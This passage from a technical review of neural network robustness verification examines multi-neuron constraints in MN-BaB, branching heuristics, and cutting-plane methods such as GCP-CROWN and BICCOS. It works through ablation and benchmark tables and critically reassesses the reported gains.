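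Reusing the old constraint loses nothing when the search splits one of the two neurons themselves. On the half with h1 ≥ 0, where y1 = h1, the old constraint becomes y2 ≤ 1 − x2, and recomputing the hull would give the same inequality. How much a real search loses by reusing constraints therefore depends on where it splits. The published experiments do not measure this loss.

### Choosing splits with the multipliers

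BaBSR and FSB estimate how much splitting a neuron would improve a bound that uses only single-neuron relaxations. Their scores can be misleading when the verifier also uses multi-neuron constraints, because a neuron with a loose triangle relaxation may have little error left once those constraints are added.

Ferrari and colleagues designed Active Constraint Score branching (ACS) to take the constraints into account. If γ is positive after the gradient ascent, its constraint is active, which means that the point with the lowest relaxed f satisfies it with equality. The products γ·P and γ·P̂ measure how sensitive the bound is to the outputs and inputs that appear in the active constraints. The score of neuron j is

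s_j = |γ·P|_j + |γ·P̂|_j,

and the verifier splits the neuron with the highest score. The split makes that neuron exact, which effectively tightens the active constraints that contain it. Computing the scores takes no extra backward pass, since the ascent has already produced γ.

The score measures how much the bound depends on a neuron's constraints, not how much a split would raise the bound. In the two-neuron example with γ = 1, each neuron scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, although the bound is already exact and no split could improve it. MN-BaB would not split there because it has proved the property, but in an open subproblem, a tight constraint adds as much to the score as a loose one that matters equally to the bound. A neuron in no active constraint scores zero, however loose its triangle is.

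The second new rule, Cost Adjusted Branching (CAB), divides a neuron's score by the estimated cost of splitting it. It works with any score, including BaBSR's, and does not need multi-neuron constraints. The cost is the number of floating-point operations for recomputing the ranges after the split. For a neuron in layer k of a network with L layers, it is

cost(k) = 2·d_(k+1)·C_(k+1) + … + 2·d_L·C_L,

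where d_i is the number of neurons in layer i and C_i the cost of one backward pass from layer i to the input. The factor 2 covers the lower and upper ends of each range. C_i adds up the costs of the layers that the pass crosses:

- A fully connected layer costs one operation per weight.
- A convolutional layer costs its number of neurons times the square of the kernel width.
- A ReLU layer costs one operation per neuron plus one per multi-neuron constraint.

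Splits near the output take much less computation by this formula. Take a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and a single output, and suppose each layer takes one unit of computation to cross. Splitting a neuron in the last hidden layer requires recomputing only the output, which takes 2·6 = 12 units. Splitting one in the fourth hidden layer takes 1,012 units, and splitting one in the first takes 2,812. A first-layer neuron would need a score more than 230 times as high as a last-layer neuron's to be the better choice.

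The formula covers only the next bounding step. A split that is quick to bound but achieves little leaves more work for later, which the formula omits. Ferrari and colleagues nevertheless found the one-step estimate to be a good proxy for the total computation a split requires.

### What each component contributed

The runs without branching on ResNet6-A and the more strongly regularised ResNet6-B are part of a larger ablation on the same 100 images, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 600 seconds per image. Each cell shows verified accuracy and average time.

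| Branching | Multi-neuron constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 30%; 0.4 s | 58%; 0.7 s |
| None | Yes | 39%; 13.2 s | 61%; 4.1 s |
| BaBSR | No | 42%; 247.1 s | 61%; 78.3 s |
| BaBSR + CAB | No | 46%; 219.3 s | 63%; 64.9 s |
| FSB | Yes | 45%; 239.7 s | 64%; 67.0 s |
| BaBSR | Yes | 47%; 212.8 s | 63%; 65.5 s |
| BaBSR + CAB | Yes | 48%; 202.7 s | 65%; 51.1 s |
| ACS | Yes | 51%; 186.4 s | 65%; 52.0 s |
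| ACS + CAB | Yes | 55%; 170.7 s | 67%; 37.8 s |

On ResNet6-A, the direct benefit of multi-neuron constraints shrinks as the search improves. With them, the verifier proves nine more images without branching, five more with BaBSR, and two more with BaBSR and CAB. Splitting and multi-neuron constraints evidently prove some of the same images, so the gain from using both is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. On ResNet6-B, the constraints add three images without branching and two with BaBSR, with or without CAB.

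On ResNet6-A, CAB alone helps nearly as much as multi-neuron constraints. Adding CAB to plain BaBSR verifies four more images, while adding the constraints verifies five more.

The largest gain on ResNet6-A comes from ACS. With CAB and multi-neuron constraints in use, replacing BaBSR with ACS raises verified accuracy from 48% to 55%. This gain is an indirect benefit of the constraints, because ACS cannot run without them. The best configuration without constraints verifies 46 images, and the best with them verifies 55. Of the nine extra images, two come from adding the constraints without changing the branching rule, and seven come from ACS. On ResNet6-B the gain is four images, two from the constraints and two from ACS.

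This breakdown also explains the headline figures. Ferrari and colleagues report that multi-neuron constraints increase the number of verified samples on ResNet6-A by 20%, from 46 to 55, but this gain includes the effect of ACS. ETH SRI reports a 31% gain, from 42 to 55, which also includes the effect of CAB, which a verifier without multi-neuron constraints could use too.

FSB was the strongest branching rule in the triangle-based experiments of Li and colleagues, but on ResNet6-A with multi-neuron constraints it verifies 45 images, two fewer than BaBSR and six fewer than ACS. FSB computes actual bounds for its trial splits, but those bounds leave out the multi-neuron constraints. The ablation doesn't include FSB without constraints, so it doesn't show how many images the best triangle-based search could verify in the same code.

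On ResNet6-B, verification with the constraints but no splitting proves 61 of 100 images robust, averaging 4.1 seconds per image. BaBSR without the constraints also proves 61, but averages 78.3 seconds. This is the clearest case in the ablation of tighter relaxations replacing splits, although the difference in times exaggerates the benefit. No verifier could prove more than 71 of the images robust, because the network misclassifies the others or an attack succeeds on them, so BaBSR left ten undecided. If each of those ten ran to the 600-second limit, together they add 60 seconds to BaBSR's average, whereas the run without splitting stops after computing one bound for each.

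### Far fewer subproblems, a few more proofs

Ferrari and colleagues also found that the constraints reduce the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude. ACS reduces it by another one to two orders compared with BaBSR on about three quarters of the ResNet6-A properties and all the ResNet6-B ones. These reductions seem hard to reconcile with a gain of two to five images under the same branching rule.

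Part of the explanation is how they counted subproblems. For each property, they compared how many subproblems the two versions needed to reach the same lower bound on f. That bound was zero if both versions proved the property, and otherwise the lower of their two final bounds. A version can therefore reach a bound of, say, −0.3 with a hundredth of the subproblems and still not prove the property. The comparison also excludes properties that both versions proved before branching.

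The constraints also make each subproblem take longer to solve. If the factor of 33 at the root of ResNet6-A held throughout the tree, cutting the number of subproblems by a factor of 100 to 1,000 would make verification only about 3 to 30 times faster, or somewhat more if the verifier computes the constraints only once.

Even a large speed-up produces few new proofs under a fixed time limit. With a 10-minute limit, a threefold speed-up helps only with images that would otherwise have taken 10 to 30 minutes, and a thirtyfold speed-up extends this range to 5 hours. Search trees grow exponentially, so solving times for the hard images may span a much wider range. Reducing the number of subproblems a hundredfold saves about seven levels of a full binary tree, so an image whose proof needs twenty levels more than the time limit allows remains undecided.

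Most of the images also don't help compare the methods. On ResNet6-A, the triangle relaxation alone proves 30 of the 100 at the root, and another 25 are misclassified or successfully attacked. Of the remaining 45, the best search without multi-neuron constraints proves 16 and the full MN-BaB proves 25. On ResNet6-B, only 13 images remain, of which the same two configurations prove 5 and 9. As a share of the remaining images, the gains are larger than the differences in verified accuracy, but they rest on very few images.

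Timeouts also hide much of the improvement in average times. Ferrari and colleagues found CAB faster on every property they compared, with an average speed-up of around 50%, but the average time with ACS fell by only 8% on ResNet6-A, from 186.4 to 170.7 seconds. If the 20 images still undecided there all ran to the limit, they account for 120 of the 170.7 seconds, and no speed-up that leaves them undecided can reduce that share of the average. The version with BaBSR and no constraints took up to 33 times as long as the full MN-BaB on the harder properties, though there was little difference on easy ones.

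### MN-BaB against other verifiers

Ferrari and colleagues compared MN-BaB with three other tools. β-CROWN relies on many splits and bounds that are quick to compute. OVAL is a branch-and-bound framework whose tighter constraints each involve only one ReLU output. ERAN also uses multi-neuron constraints, combining PRIMA's with a partial mixed-integer encoding, but it uses a general solver for the search. The last column gives the share of images on which an attack failed, which is an upper limit on the share any verifier can prove robust. The first five rows cover 1,000 images each, and the ResNet rows cover 100 each.

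| Network | ERAN | OVAL | β-CROWN | MN-BaB, BaBSR + CAB | MN-BaB, ACS + CAB | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 73.2%; 38.4 s | 69.8%; 26.2 s | 71.6%; 46 s | 71.0%; 21.3 s | 70.3%; 26.2 s | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 78.6%; 6.0 s | – | 77.7%; 78 s | 78.3%; 20.8 s | 77.2%; 46.2 s | 78.6% |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.5%; 142.0 s | – | – | 19.2%; 86.2 s | 17.6%; 90.9 s | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 47.2%; 54.4 s | 46.2%; 17.7 s | 46.3%; 18 s | 46.1%; 16.4 s | 45.8%; 18.0 s | 48.1% |
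| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 48.2%; 128.1 s | 50.6%; 42.0 s | 50.3%; 55 s | 49.4%; 49.5 s | 51.5%; 37.0 s | 55.0% |
| ResNet6-A | 45%; 114.6 s | – | 52%; 263.4 s | 48%; 202.7 s | 55%; 170.7 s | 75% |
| ResNet6-B | 66%; 48.6 s | – | 67%; 105.7 s | 65%; 51.1 s | 67%; 37.8 s | 71% |
| ResNet8-A | 11%; 362.5 s | – | 18%; 497.3 s | 19%; 390.7 s | 23%; 371.0 s | 70% |

ERAN verifies more images than every branch-and-bound tool on both ConvSmall networks and on MNIST ConvBig. On the two MNIST networks it reaches the upper limit, so no image is left undecided. This surprised Ferrari and colleagues because these networks were standard benchmarks for branch-and-bound verifiers. They concluded that new tools need harder benchmarks.

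A network's neuron count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. ERAN decides every image on MNIST ConvBig, which has 34,688 neurons, in 6 seconds on average, but it leaves 30 of 100 images undecided on ResNet6-A, which has 10,340. ETH SRI points out that many established benchmarks use very small networks, or networks trained with methods that make verification easier but reduce accuracy.

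MN-BaB does best on the networks that ERAN can't handle. It has the highest verified accuracy on ConvSuper, CIFAR-10 ConvBig, ResNet6-A and ResNet8-A, and ties with β-CROWN on ResNet6-B in about a third of the time. The gain of up to 28% that Ferrari and colleagues report is an increase from 18 to 23 verified images on ResNet8-A, where 47 images that survived the attack still remain undecided. On ConvSuper, they found no configuration of OVAL or β-CROWN that fitted into memory, so that result doesn't compare multi-neuron constraints with bounds that take less compute.

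BaBSR with CAB verifies more images than ACS on all three MNIST networks and on CIFAR-10 ConvSmall. Ferrari and colleagues suggest that larger networks have more active constraints, which makes the ACS scores more informative. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results but not ConvSuper, the largest network in the table, where ACS does worse.

The comparison with β-CROWN is less favourable to MN-BaB than it looks. Ferrari and colleagues took β-CROWN's figures for the two ConvSmall and two ConvBig networks from a workshop version of Wang and colleagues' paper. The β-CROWN results given earlier, 72.7% in 7 seconds on a small MNIST network and 51.6% in 15 seconds on a larger CIFAR-10 one, appear to be for MNIST ConvSmall and CIFAR-10 ConvBig, since the sample sizes and upper limits match. If so, β-CROWN verifies more images than MN-BaB on the first network. On the second, it verifies practically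 the same number in less than half the time, though perhaps on different hardware.

The evidence against fast bounds therefore comes mainly from the three ResNets. On ResNet6-A, β-CROWN verifies 52 images and MN-BaB with ACS and CAB verifies 55, but MN-BaB without multi-neuron constraints verifies only 46. β-CROWN and this last version of MN-BaB both use triangle relaxations, so the six-image gap between them must come from other differences in the tools. That gap is larger than the full MN-BaB's three-image lead over β-CROWN. These 2022 results cover 100 images per network, and a three-image lead could disappear on another sample. In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, MN-BaB verified fewer images than β-CROWN on three of four CIFAR-10 networks.

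Memory limits the approach as well. MN-BaB bounds subproblems in batches whose size depends on the layer of the split, because a split in a later layer leaves fewer ranges to recompute. The batches hold 100 to 250 subproblems on CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, but 3 to 16 on CIFAR-10 ConvBig, 2 to 64 on ResNet8-A, and 1 to 8 on ConvSuper. The GPU can therefore process few subproblems in parallel on the networks where tighter bounds are supposed to help most. β-CROWN had the same problem on a residual network, so the multi-neuron constraints are not the only cause. Four years later, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* still describes computing such constraints for every neuron in a larger network as too demanding.

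MN-BaB came second among eleven tools in the 2022 verification competition. According to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, the competition version computed its multi-neuron constraints on the CPU and ran the bound propagation on the GPU. It could also split the input box or pass the full mixed-integer problem to a solver, and its developers chose the mode by hand for each type of benchmark. Its second place is therefore evidence for the combination of methods rather than for multi-neuron constraints in particular.

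PRIMA's constraints connect only the inputs and outputs of neurons within one layer, and they do not involve the ReLU indicators z. The multiplier method is more general. Ferrari and colleagues note that MN-BaB could enforce linear constraints across arbitrary layers by adding them at the start of the backward pass, before it substitutes anything.

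## The case for cutting planes shared across the search tree

General-purpose mixed-integer solvers can use constraints that MN-BaB does not, which link neurons in different layers and involve the ReLU indicators z. Zhang and colleagues found that such a solver could fairly quickly settle some properties on which the best neural network verifiers ran out of time, sometimes without branching at all. It explored far fewer branches because it generated effective cuts before branching. Their 2022 method, GCP-CROWN, uses such cuts inside bound propagation.

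On this view, a constraint can link neurons in any layers, and the verifier computes it once and uses it in every subproblem. The set-up work S in the break-even condition S + N_tight·c_tight < N_loose·c_loose is therefore done only once for the whole tree. Whether the condition holds then depends mostly on how many subproblems the cuts save and how much they slow down each bound computation.

### A cut over any variables

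The exact encoding of the network has three variables for each unstable neuron: the input h, the output y and the indicator z. A general cut is a linear inequality over all of them, from every layer at once:

sum over all layers of (H·h + G·y + Q·z) ≤ d.

Each cut is one row of the matrices H, G and Q and one entry of d. A split on h ≤ 0 is a row with a single 1 in H and zeros elsewhere, so β-CROWN handles a special case of this form. MN-BaB handles another, P·y + P̂·h ≤ p, where G = P, H = P̂ and Q = 0. Each of its rows has non-zero entries only for a small group of neurons in one layer.

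MN-BaB's multipliers could already handle constraints across layers, so the main addition is z, the only variable in the encoding that must be a whole number. Classical integer programming cuts, such as Gomory cuts and mixed-integer rounding cuts, rely on such variables, so they cannot be applied to the triangle relaxation, which has already eliminated z.

### How the multiplier enters the bound

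Each cut enters the bound with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, like any other added constraint. The backward pass adds the cut's terms layer by layer. At the outputs of a ReLU layer, the coefficient of y changes from a to a′ = a + λG, and a new term q·z appears, with q = λQ. The verifier now has to remove z as well as replace y. It can add the terms in h after it has replaced y.

If a′ is positive or zero, the verifier replaces y by a line αh as before, and sets z to 0 or 1, whichever makes q·z smaller. If a′ is negative, it needs an upper limit on y, and the exact encoding offers two: y ≤ u·z and y ≤ h − l(1 − z). The verifier mixes them, with weight π on the limit that contains h and weight |a′| − π on the other, and chooses π so that z cancels:

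π = (u·|a′| − q)/(u − l).

If this value falls outside the range from 0 to |a′|, the verifier moves it to the nearer end and sets z to 0 or 1 to deal with what remains. With q = 0, the mixture is the upper side of the triangle. A cut that contains z makes q non-zero and tilts this line. (The theorem as printed in 2022 has a plus sign before q, but the lemma behind it gives the minus sign.)

The verifier tunes λ and the slopes together by gradient ascent. Setting the λ of every added cut to zero gives β-CROWN's bound. Unlike β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN may not match a linear-programming solver even with the best multipliers, because its formula sets π for each neuron separately, without accounting for the effect on earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues note that optimising π as well would close this gap.

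### A solver on the CPU and a search on the GPU

GCP-CROWN can enforce any cut but doesn't find cuts itself. Zhang and colleagues take theirs from cplex, a commercial mixed-integer solver. (Its rival gurobi is usually faster on these problems, but it can't export its cuts.) The two halves of the verifier run in parallel:

1. One process encodes the verification problem as a mixed-integer program and starts a separate cplex run for each rival class. Branching is off, so cplex spends all its time on cuts for the root problem.
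2. The main process starts branch-and-bound on the GPU without waiting.
3. In each round of the search, the main process fetches any new cuts and uses them in all later bounds.

Cuts for the root problem are valid in every subproblem. If CPLEX produces no cuts, the search continues as β-CROWN. The set-up work takes CPU time but barely delays the GPU.

GCP-CROWN also changes the search order. Most verifiers process the subproblem with the lowest bound first, but when more subproblems are unresolved than fit into one batch, GCP-CROWN starts with those that have the highest bounds. These are easy and need few cuts or none, so it can verify them while the cuts are still weak. Splitting the hardest ones early would quickly increase the number of subproblems, and bounding them all again with the stronger cuts could take a long time. For the same reason, GCP-CROWN begins with the easiest rival class,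 which gives cplex more time to work on the hard ones.

The oval20 benchmark has 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks and a one-hour time limit. Because GCP-CROWN shares its code with β-CROWN, comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the cuts. The table gives the average time, the average number of branches and the share of properties that timed out.

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with solver cuts |
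|---|---|---|
| Base | 118.2 s; 208,018; 3% | 4.1 s; 2,581; 0% |
| Wide | 78.3 s; 116,913; 2% | 3.0 s; 2,095; 0% |
| Deep | 5.7 s; 41; 0% | 3.9 s; 111; 0% |

Time-outs account for most of the difference in time. Three time-outs of 3,600 seconds each contribute 108 seconds to β-CROWN's 118-second average on the Base network, and two contribute 72 seconds to its 78-second average on the Wide network. The cuts therefore helped mainly by settling five properties that splits alone had not settled in an hour. They saved a few seconds on each of the other properties. The cuts did not reduce the number of branches on the Deep network, where β-CROWN already needed few.

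The averages also give a rough estimate of c_tight. Dividing total time, including start-up, by the number of branches gives about 0.6 milliseconds per branch for β-CROWN on Base and 1.6 for GCP-CROWN. On Wide, the time per branch roughly doubles. With MN-BaB's constraints, computing a bound at the root took 6 to 33 times as long, but those measurements are from other networks and include the time to compute the constraints.

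### What the solver's cuts look like

Zhang and colleagues examined their cuts on oval21, a harder benchmark of 30 images with nine rival classes each. Bound propagation without splits settled all but 39 of the 270 properties. For these 39, CPLEX generated between 318 and 4,162 cuts per property, averaging 1,683.

The average bound at the root was −2.54, and the cuts raised it by 0.51 on average, about a fifth of the distance to zero. The improvement ranged from 0.04 to 1.54. Four of the 39 properties needed no branching, but the verifier still had to search for the other 35, so the cuts mostly help by shortening the search.

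| Content of the cut | Number of cuts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one indicator z | 65,647 | 100% |
| Variables from several layers | 65,301 | 99.5% |
| At least one network input | 65,197 | 99.3% |
| At least one ReLU output y | 51,617 | 79% |
| At least one ReLU input h | 23,600 | 36% |

MN-BaB could not express any of these cuts directly, since all of them contain z. Zhang and colleagues conclude that constraints within a single layer are not optimal in general. The counts of cuts generated by cplex don't establish this alone, because they don't show which cuts raised the bound. A verifier can also sometimes eliminate z from a cut, as the triangle relaxation does, and keep an equally useful inequality in h and y.

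The two-neuron example shows why the network's inputs are useful. There, h1 = x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2, and 1 + x2 is never negative on the box, so y1 ≤ 1 + x2. Likewise, y2 ≤ 1 − x2. Each inequality involves only one neuron, but the shared input x2 links them, and adding them gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2 and hence f ≥ 0.5, the true minimum.

Like MN-BaB's reused constraints, cuts generated once at the root can become less useful deeper in the tree, where splits have tightened the bounds l and u.

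### Cuts from subproblems already proved

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) obtain cuts from the search itself in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. After proving a subproblem, a verifier ordinarily discards it and does not use the result in the rest of the tree. Their method, BICCOS (branch-and-bound inferred cuts with constraint strengthening), turns the proved subproblem into a cut.

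Suppose the verifier splits on h1 and h3 and proves the part where h1 ≤ 0 and h3 ≤ 0. Any remaining counterexample must have at least one of the two neurons active, which gives the cut

z1 + z3 ≥ 1.

In general, let A be the set of neurons that the proved subproblem fixes as active, and B the set that it fixes as inactive. The cut is

(sum of z over A) − (sum of z over B) ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of neurons in A. To derive it, count the splits that a point satisfies. Each neuron in A contributes z and each neuron in B contributes 1 − z, so a point inside the proved part scores |A| + |B|. Points elsewhere violate at least one split and score at most |A| + |B| − 1. Subtracting |B| from both sides gives the cut.

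This inequality removes real behaviour of the network. Inputs for which both neurons are inactive may well exist, but the verifier has already shown that f is positive there. After adding the cut, it bounds f only on the part of the box still in doubt, and a positive bound on that part completes the proof. The cut applies to only one property. A proof against a different rival class needs its own cuts, because f is a different function there.

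The cuts also require a change to GCP-CROWN, because a cut may contain the z of a neuron that the current subproblem has already split, which makes z a constant. Zhou and colleagues write that the original formulas do not account for this and could give incorrect results. Rewriting every cut for every subproblem would be slow, so they keep one shared set of cuts and treat split neurons separately in the backward pass. If z = 1, its coefficient q is added to the bound as a constant, and if z = 0, nothing is added. The split itself keeps a multiplier, as in β-CROWN.

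### Why a new cut does nothing in its own tree

The cut z1 + z3 ≥ 1 is useless in the tree that produced it. If the first split was on h1, every subproblem with h1 ≥ 0 has z1 = 1 and already satisfies the cut. The sibling of the proved subproblem, with h1 ≤ 0 and h3 ≥ 0, has z3 = 1, so it does too.

This is true of every such cut. The paths from the root to the proved subproblem and to any open subproblem diverge at a split on some neuron, which is active on one path and inactive on the other. Its indicator therefore has the opposite value in the open subproblem, and this alone satisfies the cut.

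BICCOS has two remedies: shortening the cut so that it no longer includes the split where the paths diverge, and using the cut in a different tree.

### Dropping the splits a proof did not need

A subproblem at depth ten has ten splits, but the proof may need only four of them. If h3 ≤ 0 alone suffices in the example above, the cut shrinks from z1 + z3 ≥ 1 to z3 ≥ 1, and the verifier can treat neuron 3 as active throughout the half with h1 ≥ 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing a neuron from a cut makes the cut strictly stronger, and their strengthening loop searches for neurons to remove.

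1. Score each split of the proved subproblem by how much the lower bound rose when the search added it.
2. Keep every split whose multiplier is positive, since the current bound depends on it. From the rest, drop those with the lowest scores.
3. Compute the bound again with only the remaining splits and the cuts found so far.
4. If the bound is still high enough to prove the property, add the shorter cut to the shared set and return to step 2 with the smaller set of splits. If not, stop.
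5. Merge pairs of cuts where possible. For example, z1 + z2 ≤ 1 and z1 − z2 ≤ 0 together force z1 = 0.

A zero multiplier does not prove that a split is unnecessary, because the bound might depend on that split under a different setting of the other multipliers. The loop is sound regardless of the scores because step 3 recomputes the bound. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues set the drop threshold at 50%, ran the loop once per subproblem, and strengthened cuts only during the first 40 rounds of the search.

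Cuts with few terms are easiest to derive from subproblems with few splits. BICCOS therefore searches breadth-first, starting nearest the root, so that it finds general cuts early. GCP-CROWN instead explores the easiest subproblems first, which gives an external solver time to run.

### Growing several trees

A cut that has no effect in the tree that produced it can be useful in a tree that splits neurons in a different order. Before the main search, BICCOS grows several trees side by side for a few rounds, each with different splits, and all of them share their cuts. It gives priority to subproblems with the highest bounds. After a short time limit, it keeps the tree it has expanded most often, along with the cuts from all the trees, and discards the other trees. The experiments used five rounds, each splitting the 50 best subproblems into 400 new ones.

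In the two-neuron example, the search that begins with h1 proves the half h1 ≤ 0 and has a bound of −0.5 on the other half. Now let a second tree begin with h2. It proves the half h2 ≤ 0, which gives the cut z2 ≥ 1. In the first tree's open half, where y1 = h1 and the coefficient of y2 is −1, this cut adds λ(1 − z2) to the bound. So q = −λ, and since l = −2 and u = 2, the weight is π = (2 + λ)/4 for λ up to 2. The bound becomes

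f ≥ 1.5 + λ/2 − h1 − (2 + λ)/4 · h2,

and its minimum over the box is λ/2 − 0.5. With λ = 0 this is the old −0.5. Any λ above 1 proves the subproblem, and λ = 2 gives the true minimum of 0.5. The cut has moved the line for y2 from the upper side of the triangle to y2 = h2, without a split on h2. In so small a tree it saves nothing, because the two trees together take six bounds where one tree took five.

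Inferred cuts are weak when the network consists of m separate copies of this example. No bound becomes positive until splits have removed the error from all m copies, so the cut from a subproblem proved this way contains at least one indicator for a necessary split in each copy. The triangle relaxation is loosest at a point where every z equals 0.75. The cut can be rearranged to require a sum of at least 1, and each copy contributes at least 0.5 to that sum at this point. With two or more copies, the point therefore satisfies all such cuts, and the root bound does not change. The cuts begin to help only when splits have settled all but one of the copies.

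### What the ablation found

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on seven small image classifiers, with 200 images each and a limit of 200 seconds, and on three competition benchmarks. "Base" means inferred cuts with strengthening. "Auto" uses the size of the problem to determine whether to add multi-tree search, solver cuts or both. The last column gives the upper limit on what any verifier could prove. Figures are percentages, either verified accuracy or the equivalent share of properties.

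| Benchmark | β-CROWN | Solver cuts | Base | Base + multi-tree | Auto | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
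| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| oval | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

The base version proves more properties than β-CROWN on all ten benchmarks, by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points. Whether it also beats solver cuts depends on the network. On oval, cplex's cuts settle 25 of the 30 properties, while the base version settles 22. On the other small CIFAR networks (CNN-A), the two are within a point of each other. The base version's inferred cuts do better on the larger CNN-B networks, and on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The automatic version, which can use both kinds of cut, is best or tied for best on every benchmark except MNIST, so the two kinds seem to complement each other.

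The table does not support Zhou and colleagues' claim that multi-tree search significantly boosts performance. Compared with the base version, it verifies one more image on each CNN-B network, does worse on four benchmarks and makes no difference on the other four. The 54.5% they cite for CNN-B-Adv comes from the automatic version; multi-tree search alone reaches 52.5%.

The ablation doesn't test inferred cuts without strengthening or with a different search order. The first test is unnecessary because a proof shows that an unstrengthened cut has no effect in the tree that produced it. Without the second test, the ablation can't separate the gain due to the cuts from the gain due to the breadth-first order.

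The appendix gives the average number of subproblems visited and cuts generated, over the hard instances that branch-and-bound verified. β-CROWN generates no cuts.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | Solver cuts | Base | Base + multi-tree | Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 3,145 | 5,469; 493 | 3,331; 113 | 3,543; 133 | 2,858; 612 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 63,810 | 28,559; 353 | 18,614; 169 | 20,134; 160 | 9,903; 507 |
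| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | 14,874 | 15,314; 565 | 7,836; 131 | 7,471; 132 | 6,731; 691 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 24,966 | 27,780; 437 | 11,832; 118 | 12,238; 121 | 15,776; 598 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix-4 | 1,566 | 18,271; 603 | 26,609; 154 | 8,254; 144 | 10,060; 752 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 18,106 | 17,310; 274 | 9,804; 163 | 9,013; 199 | 12,783; 332 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv-4 | 20,987 | 37,662; 268 | 7,546; 91 | 11,586; 91 | 17,886; 352 |
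| oval | 36,299 | 13,182; 5,635 | 10,589; 148 | 7,378; 135 | 20,938; 5,718 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,886 | 1,884; 0 | 1,465; 129 | 892; 148 | 1,216; 146 |
| TinyImageNet | 907 | 809; 0 | 903; 135 | 897; 169 | 874; 182 |

The base version needs only 90 to 170 cuts per instance. At best, on CIFAR CNN-A-Adv and oval, it reduces the number of subproblems by a factor of 3.4, which is equivalent to removing fewer than two levels from a full binary tree.

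These averages probably understate the savings. If each one covers the instances that the method itself verified, as the caption suggests, a stronger method's average includes harder instances. This would explain the result on CNN-A-Mix-4, where the base version visits 17 times as many subproblems as β-CROWN but also proves eight more images. Zhou and colleagues attribute the increase to the complexity of the models. The TinyImageNet result is harder to explain, because the base version visits almost exactly as many subproblems as β-CROWN but takes 13.9 seconds on average against 28.9. The cuts can't have halved the time without reducing the number of subproblems, so some other difference between the runs probably contributed.

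### The time spent on making cuts

Multi-tree search takes about 2 to 10 seconds per instance. Strengthening takes 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard instances, which run for a few hundred rounds of branch-and-bound. Together they can use up to 15% of a 200-second time limit. The solver cuts add a few more seconds for starting CPLEX and fetching its results, even though CPLEX runs in parallel.

Multi-tree search can only slow down an instance that β-CROWN would settle in two seconds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may slow down very easy instances, and that under a very short time limit the cuts may not have time to help. They defend the approach on the grounds that the field ranks verifiers by how many instances they settle within a fixed limit. By that measure, the base version's extra seconds were worthwhile on all ten benchmarks. Someone who has to verify many easy properties would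 judge the extra time differently.

### Why solver cuts stop at large networks

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters, and cplex produced no cuts on them. It has to solve the linear relaxation of the whole network once before it can generate cuts, and Zhou and colleagues report that it could not do so within 200 seconds. Without cuts, GCP-CROWN does the same work as β-CROWN, with some overhead. Both settled 119 instances on CIFAR-100, while on TinyImageNet GCP-CROWN settled 134 and β-CROWN settled 135. GCP-CROWN took longer on average.

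The number of cuts from the solver starts to decline well below 14 million parameters. The solver supplies thousands of cuts for the Base and Wide networks of the oval benchmarks, which have roughly 0.1 and 0.2 million parameters, estimated from their layer sizes. It supplied around 270 for the CNN-B networks, which have about 2 million. BICCOS avoids this limit because its cuts come from bounds that the search computes anyway, and it generated 129 to 182 cuts per instance on the two largest benchmarks.

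### Later work on learned cuts

The organisers' report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still lists GCP-CROWN and BICCOS as the cutting-plane methods of α,β-CROWN. Several other papers have since been published on inferred cuts or their equivalent in logic.

A conflict clause records that a certain combination of splits cannot lead to a counterexample. For example, the clause "neuron 1 or neuron 3 is active" can be written as the linear inequality z1 + z3 ≥ 1. Solvers for logical formulas learn such clauses to avoid repeating failed combinations. Zhou and colleagues argue that the linear form is more useful because it can tighten a bound even in subproblems where none of the neurons involved has been split.

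BICCOS finds unnecessary splits by trial and error. *PICID* (2025) instead works backwards through the proof that a subproblem contains no counterexample and builds its cut from only the splits that the proof used. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) shortens the cuts of both methods with an implication graph, which records which splits follow from which others. Suppose a cut rules out h1 ≤ 0 together with h3 ≤ 0, and the graph shows that h3 ≤ 0 whenever h1 ≤ 0. The split on h3 is then redundant, and the cut becomes z1 ≥ 1. The verifier can make this change without computing another bound.

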